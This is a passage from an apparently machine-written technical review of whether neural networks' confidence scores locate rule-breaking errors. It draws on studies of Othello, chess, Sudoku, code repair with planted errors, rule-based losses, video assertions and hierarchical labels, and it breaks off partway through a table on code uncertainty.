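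The kind of training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by expert players, and 5.17% of its top moves were illegal. That rate is low for so few games, perhaps because expert games resemble one another and the test games were of the same kind. Cao and colleagues describe a later study by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in which a network trained on expert games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network had apparently learned experts' habits, which can substitute for the rules only while games resemble those in the training data. Hu and colleagues' accidental 4-and-7 pattern would be a small case of the same problem.

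Balogh and Jelasity (2026) note in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that ordinary training on expert games doesn't let a network distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are rare or absent in those games. A low probability may therefore indicate a legal but bad move.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks on between 500,000 and 16 million games and found that a sequence of legal moves could lead each of them to make an illegal one. In one test, the opponent chose whichever legal move made the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often networks with ordinary training on random games eventually made an illegal move.

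| Training games | Against random legal moves | Against the searching opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67.3% | 97.2% |

More data clearly reduced errors in ordinary play, but an opponent that searched for weak points could still make almost every network err. These rates are for whole games, so a small chance of error on each move adds up. Chess also requires the network to reconstruct the board from a long list of moves, whereas a Sudoku network receives the whole grid as input. Still, a network can follow the rules in nearly all the positions it usually encounters and remain confident in illegal moves in other positions.

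### Learning the rules of Sudoku from solved puzzles

Experiments with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, suggest that how training presents the answers can matter as much as their number. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained one on 1.9 million puzzles. When it had to fill the cells from top left to bottom right, it got 58.64% of them right and solved 7.2% of puzzles. A network trained on the same solutions in a solver's order solved 87.18%, as mentioned earlier, and 94.21% when the program kept several promising partial answers at each step.

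The solver's order shows which cells follow easily from the ones already filled, though it isn't a rule, so only the first network learned from correct answers alone. Its failure doesn't prove that such training is inadequate, because the masked diffusion models discussed earlier also learned from solutions without a solver's order, and the best of them solved over 90% of puzzles by filling their most confident cells first.

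In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on solver records of 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles. Linear probes on its hidden states could tell without error whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box, but could identify the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time. The network had thus organized its information around the rows, columns and boxes that the rules apply to, although its loss had no term for them.

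The network also used this information to set its probabilities. Some of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between positions, concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits already present there. Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three of these heads one at a time. The logits of rule-breaking digits rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the area each head covered, which multiplies their weight in the softmax by 2.6 to 5.4. The logits in a comparable area that the head didn't cover fell slightly.

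In another test, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the network's hidden state so that the digit it was about to write appeared to be already in the row, column and box. At most layers, this changed the network's first choice in about 99% of cases. This is direct evidence that a network's confidence in a digit can depend on whether the digit breaks a rule. But they studied only one network, and its training records included a solver's failed guesses as well as correct answers.

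The table compares these results with others that Defresne and colleagues list. The test sets differ in difficulty, so only rows for the same system are directly comparable.

| System | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, fixed order | 1.9 million | mixed | 7.2% |
| Shah and colleagues, solver's order | 1.9 million | mixed | 87.18% |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow | 2.7 million | mixed | 97.5% |
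| Recurrent transformer | 180,000 | 17 clues | 96.7% |
| Recurrent transformer | 9,000 | 17 clues | 76.2–78.2% |
| Diffusion model | 100,000 | 33.8 clues on average | 99.2–100% |
| The same diffusion model | 100,000 | 17 clues | 0.2% |
| Defresne and colleagues | 100 | 17 clues | 100% |

According to Shah and colleagues, the recurrent transformer, which processes the grid repeatedly, has knowledge of the rules built into its design, so it isn't evidence that networks discover them. It does show how much accuracy can fall with less data. The diffusion model's collapse on puzzles with 17 clues is harder to interpret. The rules are the same in both tests, so the network may have learned shortcuts that work only on easy puzzles, or it may have learned the rules but be unable to carry out long chains of deduction. In the second case, a well-trained network would have low confidence in the cells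 it couldn't work out. Defresne and colleagues' table gives only the share of puzzles solved, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Cannot, need not or often does not

A network trained only on correct answers can link its confidence to the rules. Othello-GPT learned only from legal games, and it gives illegal moves almost no probability. General theory doesn't rule this out either. Balogh and Jelasity cite a proof that valid examples alone aren't always enough to recover the full set of valid sequences, but they also cite later work showing that a model can, in principle, learn to produce only valid ones.

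In their main text, Hu and colleagues claim that confidence need not track the rules. This version of their claim is true, and it is enough to justify checking the rules separately. Defresne and colleagues' first system reached almost zero loss but had learned only some of the rules. A network can also be well calibrated while half of its confident answers in clashing pairs are wrong.

How often confidence fails to locate errors in practice depends on the data, the network and the task. Hu and colleagues trained their visual Sudoku network on 9,000 boards, fewer than most of the networks in the table were trained on, and they didn't test whether confidence would locate more errors after training on more boards. Their result is good evidence that a network trained on that amount of data makes confident mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the missing rules or the limited data caused them.

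## Whether training on errors or on rules repairs the confidence score

A network may make confident mistakes because it lacks rules or has limited training data. Another possible reason is that it was trained only on correct answers, so it has no examples from which to learn to tell wrong elements from right ones. Researchers have tried both planting errors in the training data and adding the rules to the loss. Planting errors should repair the confidence score without any rules if the lack of wrong examples is the main problem, while adding the rules should repair it if their absence is to blame.

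### Planted errors in working programs

Zhang and colleagues tested the first repair on computer programs. They took working solutions to short Python exercises from the collections HumanEval and MBPP, and from versions of both with more tests. In each program they replaced one to five tokens with others of the same kind. In a function that checks for prime numbers, for example, `n % k == 0` can become `n % k != 0`, `range(2, n - 1)` can become `range(2, k - 1)`, and `n < 2` can become `n < 0`. They ran the tests and kept only the programs that failed, so every program in their Code Revision Benchmark contains a real error at a known position.

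Each model read the altered program once, and its confidence in a token was the probability it gave to the token present. The table shows the results for programs with a single error. The average program has 56 tokens that the model may change, which gives the chance levels in the last row. (The true levels are slightly higher, because some programs are shorter.)

| Model | Wrong token ranked lowest (Hit@1) | Wrong token among the five lowest (Hit@5) | Programs repaired in one round |
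|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B-Base | 9.4% | 59.0% | 77.6% |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 17.8% | 77.0% | 55.2% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 14.7% | 50.9% | 14.3% |
| Chance | 1.8% | 8.9% | |

The models beat chance by a factor of five to ten on Hit@1 and six to nine on Hit@5. Each program has one error, so Hit@5 equals recall when about 9% of the tokens are flagged. Hu and colleagues' confidence method caught 71% of the errors when it flagged 10% of a Sudoku grid, so confidence was about equally useful in the two tasks. Still, someone who checked only the token with the lowest confidence would usually miss the program's error.

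To repair a program, Zhang and colleagues blanked every token with a confidence of 0.9 or less and let the model fill the blanks. Dream was the model that least often gave the wrong token the lowest confidence, but it repaired the most programs. One likely reason is that the wrong token only has to fall below the cut-off, and a strong model can restore most of the correct tokens that were blanked with it. The Sudoku solver likewise restores correct digits that were blanked. But the model can also replace correct tokens with wrong ones, and after four rounds Dream's share of repaired programs had dropped to 73.2%.

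### A loss that penalizes trust in wrong tokens

The ordinary loss for masked diffusion models is computed only on the masked positions, so it does not train the network to give a wrong visible token a low probability.

Zhang and colleagues blank a random selection of tokens as usual, then replace about 10% of the remaining ones with random wrong tokens. The new loss is

L = L(blanks) + 0.1 × (1/|N|) Σ −log pθ(xᵢ | z)

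where the sum runs over the set N of replaced positions, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and z is the altered text. To reduce the second term, the network has to give the original token a high probability even though another token stands in its place. If it gives the wrong token 0.9, the original has at most 0.1, and the position contributes at least 2.3 to the average. The network learns from correct programs and planted errors alone, without any rules of Python.

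The second term counts only positions where the visible token is wrong, so a network could also reduce it by giving every visible token low confidence. This didn't happen in the eight-billion-parameter model described below, where correct tokens kept an average confidence of 0.97.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a third term that rewards confidence in correct visible tokens. On the smallest model, Open-dCoder, it made repair slightly worse. After four rounds the model had repaired 18.2% of the programs, compared with 20.5% without the term. In 53% of the programs no token fell below the cut-off, compared with 44% without the term, so more errors escaped revision. But on HumanEval programs with one to five errors, a model trained with the term ranked a wrong token lowest 47.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for one trained without it. Those two models also differed in how their learning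 rate changed during training, so the cause is uncertain. The term may have raised all the scores, which would let more errors pass a fixed cut-off without making the ranking worse.

### The comparison on LLaDA-8B

The main experiment compares two ways of fine-tuning LLaDA-8B-Base, that is, training the finished model a little further. Both used the same 12,000 documents and the same number of steps, and only the loss differed. Some of the programs in this test differ from those in the first table, so the starting values are slightly different.

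| Fine-tuning | Hit@1, HumanEval | Hit@1, all four collections | Hit@5, all four collections | Repaired in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 39.3% | 89.2% | 60.0% |
| With planted errors | 60.8% | 69.1% | 96.2% | 72.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to improve localization on HumanEval. Across all four collections, however, it more than doubles Hit@1, so some of the improvement comes from more training on code. Training on planted errors adds another 30 percentage points.

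After only 200 steps and 1,200 documents, Hit@1 on HumanEval was 53.0% for training with planted errors and 10.5% for training without them. A model is unlikely to learn much about programming from so few documents, so it probably already encoded which tokens didn't fit, and the training made this visible in its probabilities. That would agree with Oh and colleagues' probe, which found information about wrong Sudoku cells in a network's hidden states that was missing from its confidence scores.

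On HumanEval, the error-trained model gave a wrong name the lowest confidence 80.1% of the time and a wrong operator 66.0%, but a wrong number only 35.5%. Training on planted errors helped Open-dCoder, which has half a billion parameters, much less. Averaged over three training runs, its Hit@1 was 22.3% with planted errors and 14.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in both models when they repeated the experiment with different training documents.

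The 10% replacement rate had been chosen in advance. A later test of 12 rates on Open-dCoder, using HumanEval programs with one to five errors, suggests that a higher rate would have worked better. Hit@5 rose from 80.7% at a rate of 10% to 91.3% at 70%, then dropped to 87.4% at 90%. The average confidence gap between correct and wrong tokens kept growing over this range, so during training, too, it is an unreliable measure of how well the model locates errors.

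One result doesn't fit the idea that models need this kind of training. Fast-dLLM-v2-7B, which Zhang and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, gave a wrong token its lowest confidence score in 62.2% of HumanEval programs with one to five errors, compared with 17.5% for LLaDA and 10.1% for Dream. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it means that not all models without their training rank errors as poorly as LLaDA and Dream do.

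### The choice of probability

The error-trained model's success depends on which probability is used as the confidence score. The table compares the probability of the token present with the highest probability given to any token at that position, using the same three versions of LLaDA and single errors in HumanEval programs.

| Fine-tuning | Hit@1, token present | Hit@1, highest probability |
|---|---|---|
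| None | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 46.0% |
| With planted errors | 60.8% | 15.3% |

At a planted error, the error-trained model gave the wrong token an average probability of 0.19, while its highest probability averaged 0.87 and usually went to a different token. The highest probability therefore looks like confidence in the text when the model is confident that the text is wrong.

The other two versions did better with the highest probability as the score. For the model with ordinary fine-tuning, switching to this score raised Hit@1 from 15.2% to 46.0%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training on planted errors. This is good evidence that confidence is informative when the right score is used, but it comes only from HumanEval, where the ordinary model did unusually badly with the other score. Zhang and colleagues suggest a third score, the highest probability minus the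 current token's probability, but didn't test it.

The choice makes no difference in Hu and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, where every cell contains the network's most probable digit.

### Plausible errors and the model's own mistakes

A model's own mistakes are harder to spot than random wrong tokens, because the model usually writes tokens to which it assigns a high probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, drawing each wrong token from the five that Open-dCoder rated most probable at that position. For operators, the model gave these wrong tokens a typical probability about 975 times that of random ones. One such swap turns `distance < threshold` into `distance >= threshold`.

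| Open-dCoder fine-tuning | Hit@1, random errors | Hit@1, plausible errors | Hit@6, random errors | Hit@6, plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.7% | 9.2% | 57.0% | 43.4% |
| With planted errors | 22.2% | 12.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% |

Error training still helped, but its advantage in Hit@1 fell by about half, from 7.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Its advantage in Hit@6 fell by only 15%. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on Open-dCoder, so it is unknown how much of LLaDA's much larger improvement would remain.

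Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair programs that the small models had written themselves and that had failed their tests. No version of Open-dCoder repaired more than three programs in either of the two sets, which contained 940 and 865 programs. As they point out, this result is little evidence about the confidence scores. The typical failed program differed from the standard solution by 59 tokens, and only four of the 940 were within four tokens of it. Most of these programs were wrong throughout, so there was no small set of errors to locate. Hit@K also can't be calculated for them, since nobody knows which tokens count as the errors.

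A test with smaller mistakes was more encouraging. It gave a 16-billion-parameter model four tasks with many valid answers, such as shuffling a list of names. The model writes several tokens at once, and these can conflict. When the program could take back low-confidence tokens, the error-trained model's average accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Accuracy fell from 47% to 45% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning and rose from 44% to 56% for the original model. Nobody planted errors in this test, so the error-trained model had learned to do more than recognize random tokens. But the original model also improved, which suggests that its confidence already located some of its mistakes.

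### Planted errors in Sudoku

Sudoku allows a more direct test of whether a network needs to be given the rules. Zhang and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch on 36,000 puzzles, one using the ordinary loss and the other using planted errors. They then replaced 10% of the digits in solved grids with random wrong ones. The ordinary network's average confidence was about 8 times higher for correct digits than for wrong ones, while the error-trained network's was more than 10,000 times higher.

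These ratios limit the share of wrong digits that can have high confidence. No probability exceeds 1, so the error-trained network's average confidence in a wrong digit was below 0.0001. This means that at most one wrong digit in 5,000 had a confidence of 0.5 or more. For the ordinary network, the same calculation gives a limit of 24%. With 30% of the digits replaced, the error-trained network's ratio was still above 160, which gives a limit of about one in 80.

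Most of these random digits would have broken a rule, and the error-trained network learned to give them low confidence without being given the rules. This fits the earlier finding that the rules can be recovered from solved grids, and it suggests that a network doesn't need to be given symbolic knowledge for its confidence to reflect violations.

However, the test used random errors, and a network's own mistakes may be much harder to detect because they are often consistent with one another. Zhang and colleagues also tested repair, and the error-trained network did better in every setting. But they allowed changes only in a set of cells that always included all the wrong ones, so part of the localization was already done.

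### PRISM, a quality score learned from the network's own errors

Training can also use the mistakes that a network really makes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, present a method called PRISM, which adds a second output to a masked diffusion model. For every visible element, this output estimates the chance that it is correct. Training has three steps:

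1. The program blanks some cells of a solved grid.
2. The network fills a few of the blanks with its own guesses.
3. The second output reads the result and estimates, for each guess, the probability g that it matches the solution.

The loss for a guess is −log g if it is right and −log(1 − g) if it is wrong. Suppose that guesses like this one, in this context, are right with probability q. The expected loss is then

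−q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g)

which is lowest when g = q. With one guess at a time, q is the probability that the hidden cell would contain this digit, given all the other visible cells. PRISM therefore learns to predict the result of hiding an element and guessing it again, but it scores all the elements in a single run of the network. The best possible score doesn't depend on how good the original network is. A weak network only changes which guesses the second output gets to practise on.

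Kim and colleagues tested PRISM on a Sudoku network with 28.6 million parameters and 48,000 training puzzles. PRISM added only 0.13 million parameters. After a few passes through the training puzzles, the network solved more puzzles with PRISM than without remasking. It also solved more than when it chose which cells to remask at random or by its confidence when it filled them. On an example board, PRISM gave low scores to all three wrong digits and scores near 0.99 to the other cells.

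This is weaker evidence about locating errors than it seems. One board is only an illustration, and the experiment measures how many puzzles are solved, not what share of errors get low scores. The confidence score in the comparison was also outdated, because later digits couldn't change it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PRISM's second output is better than the network's current probability for the digit in the cell.

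On HumanEval, PRISM improved LLaDA-8B-Instruct's results at every number of steps tested, but its advantage over random remasking had almost disappeared at 1,024 steps. The table shows the share of exercises solved.

| Steps | No remasking | Random remasking | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 25.6% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| 512 | 34.1% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% |

Zhou and colleagues likewise found that random remasking on Sudoku improved greatly with more computation.

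PRISM did poorly on the Code Revision Benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues trained their own version of it on Open-dCoder. It ranked the wrong token lowest in 11.1% of single-error programs, compared with 14.7% for the original model's confidence and 22.8% for the error-trained model's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts PRISM at a disadvantage. PRISM learns to judge tokens that the network has just generated while other positions are still blank, but these programs had no blanks and the errors did not come from the network. The learning rates also differed.

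Both methods did worse on errors unlike those they were trained on. The error-trained model lost half of its Hit@1 advantage when plausible errors replaced random ones, and PRISM, which was trained on a model's own guesses, did badly on planted errors. Kim and colleagues point out that PRISM can't fully capture errors that affect a whole output, such as faulty reasoning. It scores each element by its neighbours, so wrong elements that fit together can all get high scores.

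### What a rule in the loss rewards

The second repair adds the rules themselves to the training. Semantic loss, an established way to do this, is based on the probability that an output would obey the rules if the program drew each element separately:

−log Σ ∏ pᵢ(cᵢ)

The sum runs over all outputs c that obey the rules, and the product runs over the elements i of each output.

AbdAlmageed uses a different formula in AS2, the system that solved all 1,000 of its visual Sudoku test boards. For each row, column and box, it multiplies a cell's probability for a digit by the chance that no other cell in the group has that digit:

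T(p)ᵢ(d) = pᵢ(d) × ∏ (1 − pⱼ(d))

Here j runs over the other cells in the group. The rule loss is the sum of the squared differences between pᵢ(d) and T(p)ᵢ(d) over all cells, digits and groups. It is zero only if the network gives one digit in every cell a probability of 1 and the grid breaks no rule.

The table shows both losses for two cells that must hold a 4 and a 7. The correct answer is 4 in the first cell and 7 in the second.

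| Network's prediction | Semantic loss | AS2's rule loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 7 in both cells | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 for each digit in both cells | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Certain of the correct order | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of the wrong order | 0 | 0 |

Both losses penalize confident clashes most, the kind of error Hu and colleagues complain about. But they also penalize justified uncertainty, and they do not penalize a confident wrong answer that obeys the rule. A rule loss can therefore reduce violations while making the remaining errors more confident. The network can learn which valid answer is correct only from the clues or the solutions.

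### How rule-based training affects calibration

In experiments by van Krieken and colleagues, networks trained with semantic loss were badly overconfident. The networks' inputs were pictures of digits, and the training labels gave only the digits' sums. The researchers chose the training examples so that more than one way of reading the digits gave the correct sums.

| Method | Sums correct | Digits correct | Calibration error for the digits |
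|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 70.6 points |
| Ensemble trained with semantic loss | 99.8% | 42.9% | 37.6 points |
| Neurosymbolic diffusion | 99.1% | 71.2% | 4.6 points |

Neurosymbolic diffusion, van Krieken and colleagues' own method, fills in the digits step by step, as a masked diffusion model does, and then calculates the sum. Its loss has three parts, which reward the network for recovering blanked digits from a reading that fits the sum, for getting the sum right, and for spreading its probability over different readings.

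Much of the good calibration seems to come from the third part. A version with the same rule of addition but a rougher formula for this part, one that ignored the known sum, had a calibration error of 37.9 points. For its confidence to be reliable, the network needed the rule and also had to stay uncertain where the rule allowed several answers.

Better calibration still doesn't locate errors. In a second task of this kind, neurosymbolic diffusion got 98.3% of the sums right but only 20.3% of the digits, with a calibration error of 2.6 points. Its average confidence was appropriately low, but that average doesn't show whether wrong digits had lower scores than right ones. The task also can't show whether confidence falls when a rule is broken, because most of the wrong digits still added up to the correct sum and so broke no rule.

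Neurosymbolic diffusion does improve accuracy on some large problems. One task is to find the easiest route across a map of 900 squares, where the network must estimate from a picture how hard each square is to cross. The method found such a route for 97.4% of the maps, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method tested.

### What AS2's repairs reveal about its confidence

AbdAlmageed doesn't report calibration or the share of errors with low confidence, but the repairs give some indirect evidence. Before any correction, AS2 got 95.6% of the boards right. The other 44 boards had about 89 wrong cells, or about two each. Applying the formula for T ten times to the network's probabilities raised the share of boards that obeyed all the rules to 98.7%.

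Another procedure corrected every board. It fixes the clues, then repeatedly picks the cell with the highest remaining confidence, writes in its most probable digit and rules that digit out for the rest of the row, column and box. It never takes a digit back, so one wrong choice would have left the board wrong. Before it reached each of the 89 or so wrong cells, it must therefore have placed the digit wrongly predicted for that cell in another cell of the same row, column or box, where it was correct. In these clashes, a correct cell always came before the wrong one in order of confidence.

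This supports combining rules with confidence, but it is unclear whether the rule loss made the confidence so reliable. AS2 was also trained on the correct digits for the empty cells, and AbdAlmageed doesn't report a Sudoku result for the same network without the rule loss. The boards were fairly easy, with about 45 clues each, compared with an average of 36.2 in Hu and colleagues' experiment. In some masked diffusion models trained only on solutions, confidence was also a good guide to which cells to fill first.

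On a simpler task, adding up digits in pictures, AbdAlmageed did compare AS2 with networks trained without the rule loss. With two digits, AS2 got 99.45% of the sums right, and the others got 99.26% and 99.37%. With eight digits, AS2 got 99.01%, and the others got 99.86% and 99.89%. AbdAlmageed attributes AS2's lower accuracy with eight digits to competition between the rule loss and the other training goals.

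Hu and colleagues' reflection vector is the clearest example of training on rules helping a network find its errors. But the vector is a separate output from the confidence score, so its success doesn't show that such training improves the score.

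## Whether the Sudoku findings hold for video, scenes, labels and program code

Any wrong Sudoku grid that keeps the clues breaks a rule. In most other tasks, an output can obey every written rule and still be wrong. A rule check can catch only the errors that break a rule, so its recall can be no higher than the share of errors that do. That share varies widely between tasks, as does the quality of the confidence scores that researchers have compared with rules.

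### Short checks on video and sensor data

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) proposed that programmers write partial rules as short functions called model assertions. An assertion takes a network's inputs and outputs and returns a number above zero when something looks wrong. Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, each at most 60 lines long. For each one, they inspected 50 random cases that it had flagged and counted how often the network had made an error.

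| Task | Rule | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic video | A vehicle should not vanish and come back a moment later | 96% |
| Traffic video | A vehicle should not appear for only a moment | 88% |
| Traffic video | Three vehicles should not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Self-driving cars | The camera and the laser scanner should detect the same vehicles | 98% |
| Television news | A face that stays in place during a scene should keep its identity, gender and hair colour | 100% |
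| Heart recordings | The diagnosis should not change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |

These figures are high for such simple rules, though samples of 50 leave some uncertainty. An assertion with a true precision of 94% would score 50 out of 50 about once in 20 samples. High precision is also easier to reach here than for flagged Sudoku cells, because a firing counts as correct if the network made an error anywhere in the flagged data. When the camera and the laser scanner disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the assertion doesn't show which.

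Kang and colleagues don't report recall, so the number of errors that the assertions missed is unknown. For example, a detector that misses a parked car in every frame triggers none of the three video rules.

The ten most confident errors found by each video assertion were ranked by confidence among all the boxes the detector had drawn. Some were at the 94th percentile, so a monitor that started with the least confident boxes would have had to flag about 94% of them to reach such an error. This shows that simple rules can find very confident errors. It doesn't show how common those errors are, because the ten were chosen for their high confidence and could be a small fraction of all the errors found.

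The percentile is also hard to interpret for vehicles that vanish from the detector's output. A missing box has no confidence score, so Kang and colleagues used the average score of the boxes in the surrounding frames. Those boxes may well be correct, in which case their high confidence is justified. A method that ranks the elements of an output can't flag a missing element.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, although they measured how useful each was for training. They chose images for people to label, then retrained the detector on them. On traffic video, using assertions to help choose the images reached a given accuracy with 40% fewer labels than picking those with the least confident predictions. On heart recordings, with only one assertion, the two methods did about equally well. The vehicle detector dates from 2016 and was trained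 on still images, so the results are weak evidence of how often current detectors make such errors.

### Road scenes with 243 rules

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote a much larger set of rules for 22 videos filmed from a car. For each box around a road user or traffic light, a network scores 41 labels, such as "cyclist", "turn left" or "pavement", and predicts every label whose score exceeds a threshold. Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels on the same box, such as red and green on a traffic light. Most of the others state what a label requires. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

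The rules allow 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible sets of labels, or about one in 441,000. They are still far from determining a single set, whereas the clues and rules of a Sudoku leave only one grid.

Errors in the training data made the set of rules less complete. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that the human labels always satisfied. They had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some labels violated it. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the labels describe a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

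Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video networks at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90% of each network's predictions broke at least one rule, reaching 99% at 0.9. A check that flags so many boxes is almost useless for finding the worst ones, although it does show which labels in a box conflict.

Many of these violations probably reflect low confidence. Two of the rules require a box to have certain labels, including at least one for the type of road user or traffic light. If no label exceeds the threshold, the box breaks exactly these two rules, and the average prediction broke about two rules. A higher threshold removes more labels, which would explain why violations are most common at 0.9. For such boxes, the rule check and the confidence score flag the same problem. But all six networks also labelled some traffic lights both red and green, with both labels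 scoring above 0.5, and a search for low scores would miss these errors.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also used the dataset to test repairs that combine rules with confidence. A solver changed each box's labels until they obeyed all the rules, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing which labels to change. The table gives the six networks' average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards correct labels on correctly placed boxes.

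| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.57 |
| Change as few labels as possible | 29.30 |
| Prefer to change the kinds of label the network usually gets wrong | 29.63 |
| The same, also taking into account the score of each label | 29.64 |

Changing as few labels as possible made all six networks less accurate, so the smallest repair was often the wrong one. Accounting for how reliable each kind of label was avoided this loss, but the individual confidence scores added only 0.01 points to the average. In visual Sudoku, by contrast, the reader's probabilities helped Mulamba and colleagues' solver get many more boards right. Incomplete rules are one likely reason for the difference, since a repaired box can satisfy every rule and still have the wrong labels. The accuracy measure is another likely reason, because it depends on how the scores rank the boxes, and the repair moved each changed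 score only just past the threshold.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also tried three ways of adding the rules to the loss. The best one for each network improved its accuracy, but none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. Combining a rule loss with the repair gave the best result overall, raising one network's accuracy from 30.78 to 31.81.

### Relations between objects in a photograph

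On Sudoku, NASR's separately trained error selector did almost as well as the reflection vector. Cornelio and colleagues tested NASR on a task called predicate classification. The network receives a photograph in which the objects already have boxes and names, and predicts how two of them are related, for example that a man is riding a horse. The rules specify what kinds of object each relation can connect. A rule might require that only a person or an animal can be "wearing" something.

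Because the names of the objects are given, a violation shows which single element is wrong. If the network predicts that a table is wearing a lamp, the error must be in the relation, "wearing". Errors are therefore easier to locate than in Sudoku, but the improvement over the unaided network was only 1 to 2%.

The limits of the rules explain this small gain more than the selector does. To estimate the most that the rules could achieve, Cornelio and colleagues applied a solver to all of the network's probabilities, which is too slow for practical use. NASR corrected most of the errors that this solver could. If "most" means more than half, a perfect selector would have gained less than 4%. The rules can't determine whether a man is on a horse or next to it, since both are possible.

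The solver that sets this limit uses both the network's probabilities and the rules, so even the best result comes from combining the two. The comparison doesn't include a confidence cut-off, which might have found errors among the many relations that break no rule.

### Labels at two levels of detail

Some classifiers give each picture two labels, a broad one such as "tank" and a specific one such as "T-72". The rule is that the specific label must belong to the broad one. Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, worked with three such sets of pictures. Paulo Shakarian's group at Arizona State University had earlier developed a method that learns rules about when a classifier is wrong, and this paper extends it. The learned rules have the form

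error_y(X) ← assign_y(X) ∧ (cond₁(X) ∨ cond₂(X) ∨ …)

which means that label y is an error on picture X if the network assigned y and at least one of the listed conditions holds. A condition can be that the network's other label contradicts y. It can also be that a different network chose some particular label for the same picture. An algorithm selects the conditions that best predict errors on the training pictures.

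The published accuracy figures imply that the hierarchy alone could reveal at most 17% of the wrong specific labels on the military vehicles. Of the specific labels, 45.7% were wrong, but only 7.8% of the pictures had two labels that contradicted each other. The 17% limit assumes that every contradiction came from a wrong specific label.

The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A picture counts as an error if either label is wrong. The third and fourth rows follow from the first two, and the last two rows come from Kricheli and colleagues.

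| | Military vehicles | ImageNet50 | OpenImage36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific labels that are wrong | 45.7% | 14.2% | 42.3% |
| Pictures with contradictory labels | 7.8% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Most of these errors that contradictions could reveal | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| F1 from flagging every picture | at least 63% | at least 25% | at least 59% |
| F1 of a network trained to detect errors | 80.2% | 69.0% | 63.7% |
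| F1 of the learned rules | 83.2% | 77.8% | 65.8% |

The learned rules did better than the trained network on all three sets, though on OpenImage36 neither did much better than flagging every picture. A check that flagged only contradictory labels would have an F1 of at most 29% on the military vehicles, so most of the rules' success must come from their other conditions. The most important of these must be the other networks' predictions, which make the method similar to an ensemble.

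These rules also give weaker evidence of an error than the rules of Sudoku do. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025), a later paper on the framework, explains that people design the conditions and an algorithm learns the rules from data. Meeting a learned rule's condition is a statistical sign of an error, like a low confidence score, whereas two contradictory labels can't both be right.

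Kricheli and colleagues compared their learned rules with a network of the same design as the classifier, retrained to predict errors. They didn't test a confidence threshold, so it remains open whether the rules catch errors that low confidence would miss. They also showed that the rules are useful for training. When they built the recovered hierarchy into the loss, accuracy on the specific military labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the share of pictures given contradictory labels fell from 7.8% to 5.4%.

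### Compilers, type checkers and tests

Programmers can check code against rules in several ways, which differ in the errors they detect and how precisely they locate them. A compiler rejects code that breaks the grammar of the language, and a type checker reports operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to text. Both usually report a line number. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can reveal any error that affects those results, but a failed test shows only that something in the program is wrong.

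*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example that shows the difference. The task is to rotate the digits of a number to the right, or reverse them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. GPT-4o's program had one wrong token, `>=` instead of `>`. A compiler and a type checker accept both versions because either comparison gives true or false. A test that shifts 12 by two places exposes the error, because the program returns 21 instead of 12, but a test that shifts it by one place does not.

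Gros and Devanbu measured how well several scores locate such lines. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for 1,775 problems, then tested them. When a program failed, they had stronger models look for the smallest change that would make it pass, and counted the changed lines as wrong. The table shows how well each score separated the wrong lines from the rest, measured by AUROC.

| Score for a line | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
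|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 |
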